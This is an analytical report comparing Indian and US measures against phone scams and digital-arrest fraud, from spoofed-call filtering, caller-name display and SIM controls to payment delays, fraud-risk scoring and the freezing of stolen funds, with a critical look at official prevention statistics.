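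A bigger problem is that the system counts only the calls it recognises as spoofed and blocks. The count would fall if gangs stopped sending spoofed calls because none connected, but also if they found a way to send calls that the system doesn't recognise. To tell these apart, DoT would need to estimate how many spoofed calls get through, for instance from test calls or a sample of the calls people report. It has published neither kind of estimate.

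The November 2026 claim is even weaker. It starts from a different figure, 3.5 crore a day, and refers to "spam calls", which would normally include unwanted marketing from inside India. One per cent of 3.5 crore is 3.5 lakh calls a day. But Free Press Journal's *TRAI Cracks Down On Spam Calls* reports that carriers' AI systems flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam calls and messages between July and September 2026, or more than 21 crore a day. Even if the great majority were texts, that is hard to reconcile with 3.5 lakh spam calls a day. The officials were probably describing spoofed calls from abroad.

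Spam complaints to TRAI also rose, from 10.85 lakh in April–June (Free Press Journal, *Indian Govt Takes Action Against 183,000 Telecom Resources*) to 15.29 lakh in July–September. Complaints also rise when reporting gets easier, so this doesn't show that spam increased. The number of flagged calls and messages fell by about a fifth between the two quarters.

### Where the callers went

Gangs tried to get around the filter. Sharma describes them using numbers beginning +091 or +0091, which look Indian at a glance, then satellite phone codes, then country codes that resemble India's +91, such as +98 (Iran), +966 (Saudi Arabia) and +977 (Nepal). DoT responded by having the gateways block numbers with fewer than eight digits and number ranges that no country had allocated. It checked the satellite codes with the operator Inmarsat. By November 2025 it had also blocked more than 309 foreign carriers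 and call brokers that kept sending spoofed traffic.

DoT also told carriers to label calls from abroad "International Call". People can report suspicious calls on Sanchar Saathi, DoT's portal and app for phone users. Complaints about foreign numbers fell from 2,776 in January 2025 to single digits by June, according to NDTV. This is some evidence that scammers didn't switch to openly foreign numbers on a large scale, but it's limited because there were few complaints to begin with, compared with hundreds of thousands of blocked calls a day.

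There is better evidence that gangs use Indian SIM cards. A SIM box holds many SIM cards. The gang sends its calls to the box over the internet, and the box dials the victim from a local SIM, so the call never passes through an international gateway as a phone call. The victim sees a real Indian number without the "International Call" label. Rediff's *Kolkata Police Uncovers SIM Box Scam Impersonating Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that fake CBI officers took ₹3.01 crore from a retired engineer and that police traced them to such a setup. A month later, Delhi police broke up a ring that used SIM boxes for digital arrests and investment fraud (Rediff's *Delhi Police Dismantles International Cyber Fraud Ring Using SIM Box Technology*, 2026).

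The government found 65 illegal telecom setups in the financial year before CIOR went live, so the method predates the filter, and these cases don't prove that the filter drove gangs to SIM boxes. No published count shows how many fraudulent calls come through SIM boxes now compared with 2024.

A gang can also buy SIM cards in India and carry them abroad. Calls from these SIMs pass the roaming check because the phones really are roaming. GASA reported that the authorities had blocked 200,000 Indian connections after seeing suspicious roaming in Southeast Asia, where many scam compounds operate. Calls made entirely within WhatsApp or another app don't pass through the gateway.

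Even if many gangs switched methods, the filter probably prevented some fraud. Spoofing from abroad cost almost nothing, whereas a SIM box requires equipment, hundreds of SIM cards and an operator in India, who can be arrested. The available figures are not enough to determine how much fraud the filter prevented.

### Showing the caller's name

Calling Name Presentation (CNAP) shows the caller's name alongside their number. The caller's carrier supplies the name, which it recorded when it checked the customer's identity documents. In the design TRAI recommended, the recipient's carrier queries the caller's carrier for the name while connecting the call. If the recipient has saved the number as a contact, the phone shows the saved name instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Caller names to show on mobile phone screens from Nov 1* (2026).

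India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT) ordered carriers to start displaying callers' names on 1 November 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *DoT directs telecom operators to roll out caller name display service*). Carriers must turn the service on for all customers with 4G or newer, without waiting for a request. DoT will decide later about 2G, 3G and landlines, which leaves out people with older phones for now. Businesses may ask to show a trading name, but the carrier must check that it is a registered trademark or has another qualifying registration.

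Officials told ANI on 6 November that CNAP was in place for all 4G and newer subscribers. Many carriers had started earlier, according to a launch-day report in Malayalam by Manorama News (2026), so comparing fraud reports from before and after 1 November will not reliably show CNAP's effect. A month is also too short to judge that effect.

CNAP depends on the blocking described above, because the carrier looks up the name from the number. A spoofed call would therefore show the name of the number's real owner. If a criminal spoofed the number of the victim's son, the phone would show whatever name the victim had saved for him. GSMA makes the general point that checks at the border can keep false numbers out of a name display or call-signing system, which would otherwise pass them on as genuine.

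CNAP also depends on SIM registration, and a case in the eastern state of Bihar shows how a gang can get around that. Investigators found more than 1,300 SIM cards in a house with a SIM box, which the CBI has tied to at least 73 cybercrime cases, including digital arrests. An Airtel distributor had allegedly issued over 700 of the cards by misusing the login details of more than a dozen shops, according to Free Press Journal's *CBI Arrests Airtel Distributor Over Illegal SIM Sales Linked To Cyber Frauds*. Many of the registered owners didn't know the cards existed. Some had visited a shop for a genuine reason and been tricked into confirming their identity several times. In other cases, somebody had reused biometric data collected for another purpose.

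A call from one of these cards would show the name of a real person in Bihar who knew nothing about it. That might still help some victims, who could become suspicious if a caller claimed to speak for the CBI while the screen showed a private individual's name. But real police officers and bank staff also call from their own phones, and a practised impostor would claim to be doing the same. The name would be even less useful if a company had registered the cards. In Bengaluru, DoT suspected 107 numbers of being used in SIM boxes, and the carrier found that it had issued all of them to a single company, Deccan Herald reported.

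Displaying names also reduces callers' privacy. Anyone who calls a delivery driver or a stranger selling furniture now reveals their registered name, which in India often also suggests religion, caste or region. A woman with reason to fear harassment may not want to share hers. The FCC has raised a similar question about domestic violence shelters. DoT's system is on by default for everybody, which leaves little room for these concerns.

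### A number range for banks and public bodies

India has also reserved numbers beginning with 1600 for service calls from banks, other financial institutions and government bodies. This is meant to help customers recognise that a call about their bank account from any other number is suspect.

The rule works only once nearly all banks follow it. In November 2025, TRAI set deadlines of 1 January 2026 for commercial banks, 1 February for large non-bank lenders, payments banks and small finance banks, and 1 March for the remaining lenders, including cooperative and rural banks. Mutual funds had until 15 February and the largest stockbrokers until 15 March. When TRAI issued the order, about 485 institutions were using the range, with more than 2,800 numbers between them. Many smaller brokers and advisers had no deadline, so an investor can still get a genuine call from an ordinary number.

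The number of times a day that users manually block 1600 calls has tripled since October 2025, according to an unnamed speaker quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *No App Can Block New 1600 Govt Calls* (2026). Some of the increase probably came from institutions moving to the 1600 range, which gave people more of these calls to block. The increase also suggests that many of the calls are unwelcome. If banks use the numbers for sales as well as for fraud warnings, customers will block both.

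TRAI responded by telling call-filtering apps not to block 1600 calls or mark them as spam, according to India TV News' *TRAI says apps cannot block calls from 1600 and 140 number series* (2026). TRAI also protected the 140 range, which registered telemarketers use, and told people who don't want marketing calls to sign up to its Do Not Disturb service. The protection for 1600 is easy to defend, because an app that labels a real fraud warning as spam can cost a customer money. Protecting telemarketers in the same order makes customers less likely to treat either range as special.

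### Disconnecting SIM cards and handsets

DoT tries to find badly registered SIM cards before anyone reports a fraud. Its tool, ASTR, compares the photographs customers supplied when they bought their SIM cards. If very similar faces appear under different names and identity papers, ASTR flags the connections, and the carriers ask the customers to prove their identity again. Customers who fail this check lose their connections. NDTV reported that ASTR had analysed 134 crore connections by July 2025. The number of connections cut off this way rose from 78 lakh, as GASA reported in April 2025, to 82 lakh in July 2025 and more than 88 lakh by February 2026.

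DoT reports several other totals, which count different things:

| Reason for the action | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the identity check after an ASTR flag | Over 88 lakh connections | February 2026 |
| Exceeded the limit on SIM cards per person | 1.75 crore numbers | July 2025 |
| Reports from the public on Sanchar Saathi | 39.53 lakh connections | February 2026 |
| Reports from police | 15.75 lakh SIM cards and 5.77 lakh handset identity numbers | June 2026 |

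The police figures come from a Home Ministry reply reported in Free Press Journal. Six months earlier, 12.21 lakh SIM cards and 3.03 lakh handsets had been blocked, according to NDTV's *Rs 8,189 Crore Saved From Being Stolen In Cyber Frauds From 2021-25*, so the number of blocked handsets had nearly doubled. Blocking a handset by its identity number stops a criminal from reusing it with another SIM card, although handsets are cheap and software can sometimes change the number. DoT has also blacklisted more than 71,000 shops and other points of sale.

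These totals measure how much DoT and the police did, not how much fraud they prevented. A person who fails the identity check may be a criminal, but may also be a migrant worker who missed the message or an elderly customer whose son bought the SIM card. NDTV's report calls the 82 lakh connections "fraudulent", but failing the check does not prove fraud.

Face-matching on this scale will also produce mistakes, even with a small error rate. If the software wrongly flagged one connection in a thousand, it would flag 13.4 lakh connections. DoT doesn't disconnect anyone on the basis of a flag alone, and first gives the customer a chance to prove their identity. This still puts the burden of proof on people who have done nothing wrong, some of whom need that phone line to receive passwords from their bank. Customers also provided these photographs to get a phone connection, and did not agree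 to have their faces searched.

Citizens made 7.93 lakh reports of suspected fraud, and DoT cut off 39.53 lakh connections based on them, about five per report. Presumably DoT traced each reported number to other lines in the same name or used in the same phone. That is a sensible way to break up a SIM box, but one mistaken or malicious report could cause someone to lose several lines. The ministry's reply did not include the number of lines restored on appeal, so outsiders can't estimate how often this happens.

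### Tying messaging apps to a SIM card

Most messaging apps check a phone number once, by sending a code to it. After that, the app keeps working even if the SIM card is moved to another phone or thrown away. A gang in Cambodia can therefore run a WhatsApp account on an Indian number without having the card, if someone in India passes on the code. Because the video call is central to a digital arrest, this gap matters more than most of those described above.

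In November 2025 the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) ordered messaging apps to adopt SIM binding. Within 90 days, apps that identify users by an Indian mobile number had to work only while the SIM card for that number was in the phone, and had to log users out of the web version at least every six hours. The telecom carriers' association supported the order. An industry group whose members include Meta and Google questioned whether DoT had the power to regulate apps in this way. It also warned that travellers who swap in a foreign SIM card would lose access to their accounts while abroad, and that people who use WhatsApp on an office computer would have to keep logging in. DoT replied that travellers who kept their Indian SIM card in the phone would notice no difference.

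The 90-day period ended at the end of February 2026. In November 2026, officials told ANI which anti-fraud systems were working and did not mention SIM binding. Their list was short, so the omission is only weak evidence that the order isn't fully in force.

If apps comply, gangs will have to keep Indian SIM cards in the phones they call from. They could still carry the cards abroad, as some already do, but investigators would then have a card, a handset number and a roaming record to follow. DoT could also disable an account by cutting off its SIM card, instead of having to ask the app company as it does now. By July 2025, DoT's measures had led to the removal of 24.46 lakh WhatsApp accounts.

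### The dispute over preinstalling Sanchar Saathi

The hardest-fought privacy dispute was over the Sanchar Saathi app, which lets users report suspicious calls, block a stolen phone and check which numbers are registered in their name. With that last function, the people in Bihar could have discovered the SIM cards they didn't know about.

In late November 2025 DoT ordered phone makers to install the app on all new phones sold in India within 90 days, and to add it to existing phones through software updates. The order also said that users must not be able to disable or restrict the app's functions. Opposition politicians and digital rights groups objected that a compulsory government app with access to calls and messages could become a tool for surveillance. Scindia replied that the app did not spy on anyone. He also said that users could delete it, which seemed to conflict with the order's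 wording. On 3 December 2025, days after the order became public, the government withdrew the requirement, saying it was unnecessary because so many people were installing the app voluntarily.

Later figures support that last point. Sharma put downloads at more than 1.2 crore in November 2025, and a year later officials told ANI that the total had reached 3.5 to 4 crore. Publicity from the dispute may have contributed to the increase. Critics could fairly ask why the government had thought compulsion was necessary.

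### Signed calls and central filtering compared

The American system attaches proof to each call, while India checks suspicious calls at the border and relies on registration for the rest.

| | United States: signed calls | India: filter and registered identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The caller's carrier, for every call | The gateway, for calls from abroad; the SIM seller, once |
| What has to work | Carriers along the route must pass on the signature | Gateways and Indian carriers must share roaming data |
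| What it establishes | Which carrier vouched for the number | That the phone is abroad; whose papers are behind the SIM card |
| How a criminal gets past it | A rented number, or a carrier that gives false grades | A SIM box, or a SIM card in a stand-in's name |
| Main privacy cost | Small for the signature itself | Names shown to strangers, face-matching, roaming records |

India's filter had an effect on its first day because it didn't need dishonest carriers to cooperate or old networks to be replaced. In the US, seven years after Congress passed the TRACED Act, about half of calls arrive with a signature. Priezkalns, who edits Commsrisk, contrasts India's speed with richer countries that spent years arguing over what was feasible. The contrast in speed is fair, but his evidence is the number of calls blocked, and a large number on the first day mainly shows how much spoofing India had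 been letting in.

The US could not simply copy India's filter. Many American companies use overseas call centres that legitimately show a US number. A roaming check works only for mobile numbers, so it couldn't tell these calls from spoofed ones, and the gateways would need a separate list of exceptions for them. The US also shares its +1 country code with Canada and much of the Caribbean. A border filter would not stop criminals who set up phone companies inside the US, where the American Bankers Association thinks much of the problem now lies. India's filter also misses calls that start inside the country, but this matters less there because a mobile network assigns the number to the SIM card and the customer can't type in a different one.

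DoT does not regard the filter as enough. Sharma asked the International Telecommunication Union for a global database of number ranges in use and for "trusted CLI" on international calls, meaning a displayed number that the receiving network can rely on. Signing calls is one way to provide this, and would let India verify genuine calls from abroad instead of inferring, as it does now, from roaming records and number patterns which calls are false.

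American policy is moving towards India's in turn. The FCC's plan to make carriers collect a government ID number from their customers would give the US something like India's SIM registration, and its proposed verified caller names resemble CNAP. The Bihar case suggests that criminals would respond by registering phone lines with other people's papers without their knowledge. Registration still helped the investigation there. Although the cards were registered to the wrong people, the CBI compared over 1,300 of the records and traced the shops that had issued the cards, and through them the distributor.

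## Stopping a payment before it leaves the account

Once a victim believes the caller, the next chance to stop the fraud is at the payment. Many Indian payments go through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts almost instantly through phone apps. Most digital payment fraud in India now consists of induced payments, which victims are tricked into making themselves, according to RBI's April 2026 discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*. RBI considers account takeovers, like the one Shweta Arya suffered, negligible by comparison. Passwords and one-time codes don't stop induced payments, so the bank has to look for other signs, such as a suspicious payee or an amount unusual for the customer.

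### Grading the payee's phone number

DoT launched the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator (FRI) on 22 May 2025 to help with the first of these. It sorts suspicious phone numbers into medium, high and very high risk, using reports from the public on Sanchar Saathi, complaints on the national cybercrime portal, and information from phone companies and banks.

Suppose a gang rents a bank account with a phone number attached, and several victims report that number. DoT rates the number very high risk. When the next victim tries to pay, the bank or payment app checks the number through a software link to DoT's platform, described in Trade Treasury Payments' *RBI mandates adoption of DoT's telecom based fraud detection system*, and gets the rating in a fraction of a second. It can then warn the customer, delay the payment or decline it. Each institution chooses its response, so one bank might decline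 a payment that another allows with a warning. RBI has told all banks to connect to the system.

The indicator can't protect a gang's first victims, because nobody has reported its phone number yet. It is also a poor fit for transfers to an account number, because the customer may never enter the payee's phone number and the customer's bank may not know it. RBI is working on a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform that would fill this gap by giving the sending bank a risk score for the payee before each transfer. RBI was still building a prototype in April 2026.

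I4C runs a second list, the Suspect Registry, launched with banks in September 2024. By 30 June 2026, I4C had shared 32.08 lakh (3.2 million) "Layer 1" mule accounts, which receive stolen money first, and 30.48 lakh other identifiers supplied by banks. Participating institutions had declined transactions worth ₹25,698 crore (about $2.9 billion), according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*.

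The value of transactions declined using the registry is more than the ₹22,931 crore that Indians reported losing to digital payment fraud in the whole of 2025. The registry may have stopped that much fraud, but its total can include legitimate transactions and several attempts at the same one. The total also can't simply be added to the FRI's. Both systems use complaints from the cybercrime portal, so a bank could decline a payment that both had flagged and report it under each.

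### What "prevented losses" means

DoT makes a bolder claim for the FRI. Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026), which reproduces much of an official release, puts the losses prevented at ₹660 crore in the first six months and ₹5,043.73 crore (about $573 million) within fifteen months. The release describes this as a nearly eight-fold increase, but the fifteen-month total includes the first six months. The monthly average rose a little over four-fold, from ₹110 crore in the first six months to about ₹487 crore in the next nine.

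The growth was also uneven. The total was just over ₹1,400 crore in mid-February 2026, and DoT attributes more than ₹2,000 crore to the four months from April. That leaves up to about ₹1,600 crore for the seven weeks in between, a much faster rate than before or after. The February figure may have been out of date when the minister gave it, or some banks may have reported several months' results at once. Either way, the total partly depends on when banks join and report, so it is a poor guide to month-by-month changes in fraud.

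The Ministry of Communications told Parliament that the figure came from financial institutions, which reported "potential frauds" prevented on the basis of declined transactions and alerts sent to customers. By September, the official release was describing the same kind of total as money that had "never left the citizen's account". A declined payment stays in the account at first, but the customer can try again from another app or send the money to a different, unflagged account. DoT has not given figures for retries, for legitimate payments stopped by mistake, or for customers who saw an alert and paid anyway.

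The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. In both cases, banks report stopping 1,000 attempted payments of ₹10,000 each, for a headline figure of ₹1 crore in prevented losses.

| Invented example | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repeat attempts at a payment already counted | 300 | 50 |
| Legitimate payments | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds in which the victim later paid another way | 200 | 100 |
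| Payments actually saved from fraud | 300 | 800 |
| Losses prevented | ₹30 lakh | ₹80 lakh |

The headline figure is the same in both cases, but the true saving is almost three times as large in Case B. Case A also has four times as many customers whose legitimate payments failed. Some of them may have been paying a shopkeeper whose number DoT had graded wrongly, and the shopkeeper might never find out why sales were failing.

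The total can also be too low. The Sachdevas made several payments over 13 days. If their bank had declined the first and they had then realised what was happening, they would have saved ₹1.05 crore, but a count of declined payments would have included only the first. DoT argues that its figure is also an underestimate because it leaves out the police work and distress that each prevented fraud avoids. That is true of the real frauds in the total, but stopping a legitimate payment by mistake creates work and distress too.

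The data to settle this already exists. Banks know which payments they declined and whether the same customer paid someone else soon afterwards, and I4C knows who later filed a fraud complaint. Following even a few thousand declined payments for a month would give a rough estimate of all three deductions in the table. The Supreme Court has started asking for similar data. Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI's digital fraud regulations before notification* that, at a hearing in October 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi sought data on the suspicious transactions banks had blocked and those they had failed to report before a fraud came to light. The second number matters because a bank can keep false alarms low by blocking hardly anything.

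### RBI's plan for a one-hour delay

In April, RBI proposed delaying transfers of ₹10,000 (about $114) or more to individuals and small unincorporated businesses by an hour, whether or not anyone had reported the payee. The sending bank would provisionally debit the account, and the customer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the customer to confirm it. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would go through as before.

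RBI called this "lagged credit", although it preferred to put the delay on the payer's side. It chose the ₹10,000 threshold using complaints to the cybercrime portal, where transactions above that amount made up about 45% of fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Delaying them would therefore cover nearly all the losses without slowing smaller payments. Splitting a large theft to stay under the threshold would be laborious, and the Sachdevas' callers would have needed more than a thousand transfers.

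The one-hour delay is meant to give the bank more time to spot the fraud and the customer time to think, away from the pressure of the call. But some payments are urgent, so RBI also proposed letting customers exempt a particular payment or payee. It acknowledged that a criminal could persuade the victim to use the exemption.

A second proposal would have a "trusted person", such as a relative, approve transfers above ₹50,000, which account for nearly 92% of reported fraud by value. RBI suggested making this compulsory for customers aged 70 and over and for people with disabilities, and optional for everyone else. Customers in the compulsory group could opt out after 24 hours, and changing the trusted person would also take 24 hours. RBI's main worry was legal, because someone with no stake in the account could in effect block its owner's payments.

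### Why a coached victim overrides a warning

A warning on a phone screen works best on a customer who hasn't yet considered the possibility of fraud. A victim of a digital arrest has usually heard a long explanation of why the payment is necessary, from someone who is still on the line. The caller can tell the victim in advance that the bank will show a warning and how to respond to it. The fake bank employee in the American version has an even easier job, because a fraud warning seems to confirm the claim that criminals are attacking the account.

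A bank's warning shows every customer the same few sentences, while the caller can hear the victim hesitate and respond with reassurance or a threat. A victim who thinks that disobeying means prison may press "continue" even while doubting the caller. Frequent false alarms make this worse, because customers who have clicked past many warnings about payments to a landlord or cousin come to assume that the next one probably doesn't matter either.

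A delay helps most when the fraud depends on haste. A parent who gets a call in a cloned voice asking for bail money within minutes might use the one-hour delay to phone the child. The delay would probably have done little for the Sachdevas, whose callers could have stayed on the call for the hour or told them to exempt the payee. Callers prepared to stay for two weeks could also wait out the day before a victim can opt out of the trusted-person check.

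The trusted person has a better chance, because that person isn't on the call. RBI considers this person unlikely to be under the same pressure, but that depends on whom the customer picks. Many people would name their spouse, and the Sachdevas' callers controlled both husband and wife. Their daughter, who eventually got them to switch off the phone, would have been a better choice.

RBI bases its case for the delay on this kind of reasoning rather than on a trial. It describes rules in other countries but gives no results for them. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud induced it. Unlike RBI's rule, the British one lets the bank maintain the hold even if the customer insists on paying. Singapore requires a wait of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device. Sweden's banks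 agreed in 2024 to add cooling-off periods, which each bank designs for itself.

Banks could run a simple field experiment, showing some randomly chosen customers a warning and others a warning plus a one-hour delay, then comparing the losses each group reported over the following months. The comparison would have to include all of a customer's accounts, or a victim who switched banks would be counted as a success. It should also measure cancelled legitimate payments and the time customers lost. Since RBI supervises nearly every institution involved, it could order such a trial before imposing a nationwide rule.

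### The November draft

RBI published draft rules on 23 November 2026 that leave out the compulsory delay, according to reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). A week later, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the safeguards RBI was exploring. That list closely matches the four options in the April paper, so the article probably mixes the earlier ideas with the new draft. The other accounts of the draft describe customer controls and the trusted person but no general delay.

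| Measure | April 2026 paper | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour delay | Compulsory from ₹10,000, with exemptions chosen by the customer | Dropped, according to press reports |
| Trusted person | Compulsory from age 70 and for people with disabilities, above ₹50,000 | Voluntary for everyone, above an amount the customer sets |
| Customer controls | One of the four options | Limits, switches for each payment channel, and a "Stop Switch" |

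Under the new version of the trusted-person check, a payment is cancelled unless the trusted person approves it within an hour. This is stricter than the April delay, under which a payment would have gone through after an hour if the customer did nothing. But the check doesn't apply to UPI, so a gang could tell the victim to pay that way instead, though limits on the size of UPI transfers would slow the theft. The check is also voluntary, so the people most likely to sign up are those who already worry about fraud.

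The Stop Switch would let customers block all future payments they initiate from an account, new payment mandates, and the account's registration on new third-party UPI apps. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* quotes RBI as specifying that existing recurring payments and loan instalments would continue. According to MK's *RBI draft*, turning the switch off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on, and banks could add a cooling period.

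The switch would help someone like Arya, whose phone the criminals controlled, if she noticed in time and they couldn't use her passwords to turn it off again. It would help much less when the victim wants to make the payment. RBI's own paper put account takeover at negligible levels, so the most prominent new safeguard seems best suited to the less common kind of fraud. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) similarly argues that customer controls can't deal with coercion and manipulation on their own and that banks must detect unusual payments as they happen.

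Limits set in advance are more promising for induced payments. The draft would let customers cap each payment, the amount sent to any one payee, or the total for a day, and these caps would override the bank's higher ones. A retired couple who never send more than ₹50,000 a day could set that as their limit before anyone is pressuring them. How well this worked would depend on how hard the limit was to raise. If the customer could raise it in two minutes with a password, it would offer little protection from a caller willing to wait.

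India's Supreme Court wants banks to do more without waiting for the customer to ask. At the October hearing, the Chief Justice asked why an unusually large transfer from a pensioner's savings shouldn't prompt the bank to step in, and the judges stressed the need for compulsory suspension of unusual transactions and physical checks that they were genuine. On 30 November, according to *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026), the Court asked RBI to consider adding rules on identifying suspicious transactions and "velocity checks", which look for too many payments, or too much money, leaving an account within a short time. Such checks might have caught the Sachdevas' transfers.

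The judges' approach would also stop more legitimate payments. A bank's software can fail to distinguish the Sachdevas from a pensioner who sells gold and sends the money to a hospital or a builder. Someone at the bank would have to question that customer and judge the answers, ideally in a branch, where a scammer on the phone can't coach the customer as easily.

None of the draft's payment safeguards is in force. RBI's lawyer told the Court in October that rules could be issued by 30 November and in operation by 31 December. But the draft is open for comment until 14 December, and its payment controls would not start until 1 July 2027. The Court has said it wants to examine RBI's rules before they are final.

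### American checks before payment

No single US regulator could impose RBI's delay on every kind of payment, so American checks vary by payment method. On Zelle, the instant payment network owned by a group of large banks, the customer's app typically shows the name registered to the payee's phone number or email address and warns against paying strangers. Customers generally can't cancel a payment once it has gone to someone already enrolled. Seeing the name can reveal a mistyped number or alert a victim who notices that "the fraud department" is a private individual. But a coached victim may already have an explanation for the name, just as a digital arrest victim may have one for a warning.

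Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH, the network that carries most American payroll and bill payments, has given banks more responsibility for catching fraud. Rules it adopted in 2024, with start dates in March and June 2026, require banks and the businesses that send payments to have risk-based procedures for identifying transfers initiated because of fraud. The rules cover payments made under "false pretenses", which includes a criminal posing as a supplier or an employee. These procedures are closer to the velocity checks the Indian judges want than to a warning screen, and banks have more time to act because ACH handles payments in batches. But each bank decides which payments carry enough risk to examine, and the rules don't apply to wire transfers or cryptocurrency.

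The strongest American powers to stop a payment concern older customers. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lets member firms hold a withdrawal or trade if they reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult who can't protect themselves. The hold can last up to 55 business days if the firm meets conditions for extending it, which is long enough to outlast even a digital arrest. Texas, Washington and other states have laws that let banks pause suspicious transactions by older or vulnerable customers. Unlike India's trusted-person safeguard, these measures don't require the customer to have signed up or to agree that anything is wrong.

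These rules permit a firm to act but don't require it to. Letting a payment through is often easier, because a bank employee who stops a customer from withdrawing her own savings risks a complaint if the purpose turns out to be genuine. Brokers must also make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, whom the firm can phone if it is worried. RBI notes that some American banks offer a similar service. The contact cannot approve or refuse a payment, which avoids RBI's legal problem but makes the check weaker.

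Cryptocurrency kiosks call for a different approach, because the bank sees only a cash withdrawal. Several states have limited how much a customer can deposit in them. California has capped deposits at $1,000 a day since 2024. A victim there would need 20 days to deposit $20,000 at one company's kiosks, and each trip is another chance to talk to someone. The cap applies whether or not the victim believes the warning on the screen. A caller can get around it by sending the victim to a rival company's kiosk or by switching to a courier. A fall in kiosk losses would therefore show that the cap worked only if losses through couriers and bank transfers didn't rise by as much.

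Only one of the American measures deals specifically with AI. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert on deepfakes. It warned that criminals were using AI-generated identity documents, photographs and video to get past banks' checks on customers, and listed warning signs, such as a customer using a webcam plug-in during a live video check. It also asked banks to include a set phrase in their reports so that investigators could find these cases. Much of the alert concerns accounts opened under false identities, so it could reduce the number of mule accounts, but it wouldn't help banks spot a real customer sending her own money to a scammer.

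These American measures are harder to evaluate than India's because they don't produce a public total. FINRA requires firms to keep records of their holds but not to publish them, and federal law bars banks from disclosing suspicious activity reports. Nacha's rules require procedures but set no target for fraud stopped. Having no public total avoids the inflated figures that declined payments can produce, but outsiders can't tell a bank whose checks stop a great deal of fraud from one that merely has the required paperwork.

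## Freezing stolen money after a report

If no check stops a payment, a hold can still freeze the money, but only while it is in an account. India's 1930 helpline accepts complaints about losses of any size. The FBI's Kill Chain took up only 3,900 cases in 2025, with an average of about $300,000 at stake.

### How a call to 1930 becomes a hold

A victim who calls India's 1930 helpline or files a complaint on the national cybercrime portal gets a 14-digit acknowledgement number. The complaint then passes automatically into CFCFRMS, the platform behind the helpline. Police use this platform to trace the money and have banks hold it before it leaves the financial system, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), a reply to Parliament. The bank that first received the money gets a ticket, holds whatever is left and reports where the rest went. The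 next bank then gets a ticket.

Suppose a victim sends ₹10 lakh to a mule account at Bank A and calls 1930 two hours later. By then the account's owner has withdrawn ₹1 lakh from a cash machine and sent ₹4 lakh each to accounts at Banks B and C. Bank A can put a hold on the remaining ₹1 lakh. The ₹4 lakh at Bank B is still there, and the bank puts a hold on all of it. At Bank C, the account's owner has spent ₹50,000 on a phone and used the other ₹3.5 lakh to buy cryptocurrency. The banks have held ₹5 lakh, half of what the victim lost. The phone shop's bank may also put a hold on the shop's account because it received stolen money, even though the shop only sold a phone.

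An hour's delay in calling could easily have cost the victim the other half. The system is therefore much better suited to quick frauds than to digital arrests, in which the callers watch the victim so that nobody else finds out. The Sachdevas' callers had almost two weeks to move the first payments before the couple got free. A person who notices a false ₹5,000 payment within minutes has a far better chance of getting the money back if the call gets through, but Shweta Arya's calls repeatedly failed to connect.

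### How the FBI asks a bank to freeze an account

The FBI tells victims to contact their own bank first. That bank can ask the receiving bank to return the transfer. The victim should also request a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if the money it returns turns out to belong to someone else. The victim then files a complaint with IC3, with full details of the transaction.

Since 2018, IC3's Recovery Asset Team has dealt with banks on victims' behalf. If a transfer within the US meets its criteria, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. When the bank replies, the team informs the local FBI office.

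A contact at the bank can help a great deal. In August 2025, the FBI team took up the case of home buyers who had wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone impersonating their lawyers. Their real lawyers had tried to reach the receiving bank without success. When the team asked, the bank reported that the full amount was still in the account and on hold. A bank has little reason to discuss a customer's account with a stranger's lawyer, so the FBI probably got an answer mainly because the bank knew who was asking.

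If a complaint shows that the money has already moved to another account, the team can also send a "second hop" request to the bank holding that account. In March 2025 an older victim in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a false account while buying a property. The team had the account frozen and learned that other victims had sent money there. The account's owner was also the victim of an overpayment scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the team started an international request.

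The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank, which found that the payment instructions were false and recalled the wire. One report had protected a later victim, which is also the aim of India's Suspect Registry.

The Kill Chain used to deal mostly with business email compromise, but in 2025 the FBI saw more cases of fake technical support and account takeover. These are harder to stop. An account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers at once, to different accounts at several banks, and the team has to pursue each one.

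### Money sent abroad

The FBI has no power over foreign banks, such as those in Hong Kong. According to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, when money is wired to a foreign account, its team checks that the complaint is complete and the amount is large enough, then forwards the complaint to FinCEN and to the FBI's office in the relevant country. FinCEN contacts its counterpart there and encourages that agency to stop the money and return it. The foreign agency follows its own country's law, so the result depends partly on how quickly that law allows it to act.

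The process has excluded smaller losses. *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, a trade association for the property title industry, listed the requirements at the time. The wire had to be international, worth at least $50,000 and no more than 72 hours old, and the victim's bank had to have sent a recall notice over SWIFT, the interbank payment messaging network. The FBI's current description mentions "established thresholds" without giving an amount. A $50,000 minimum would exclude the typical victim, since the average loss reported to IC3 in 2025 was $20,699.

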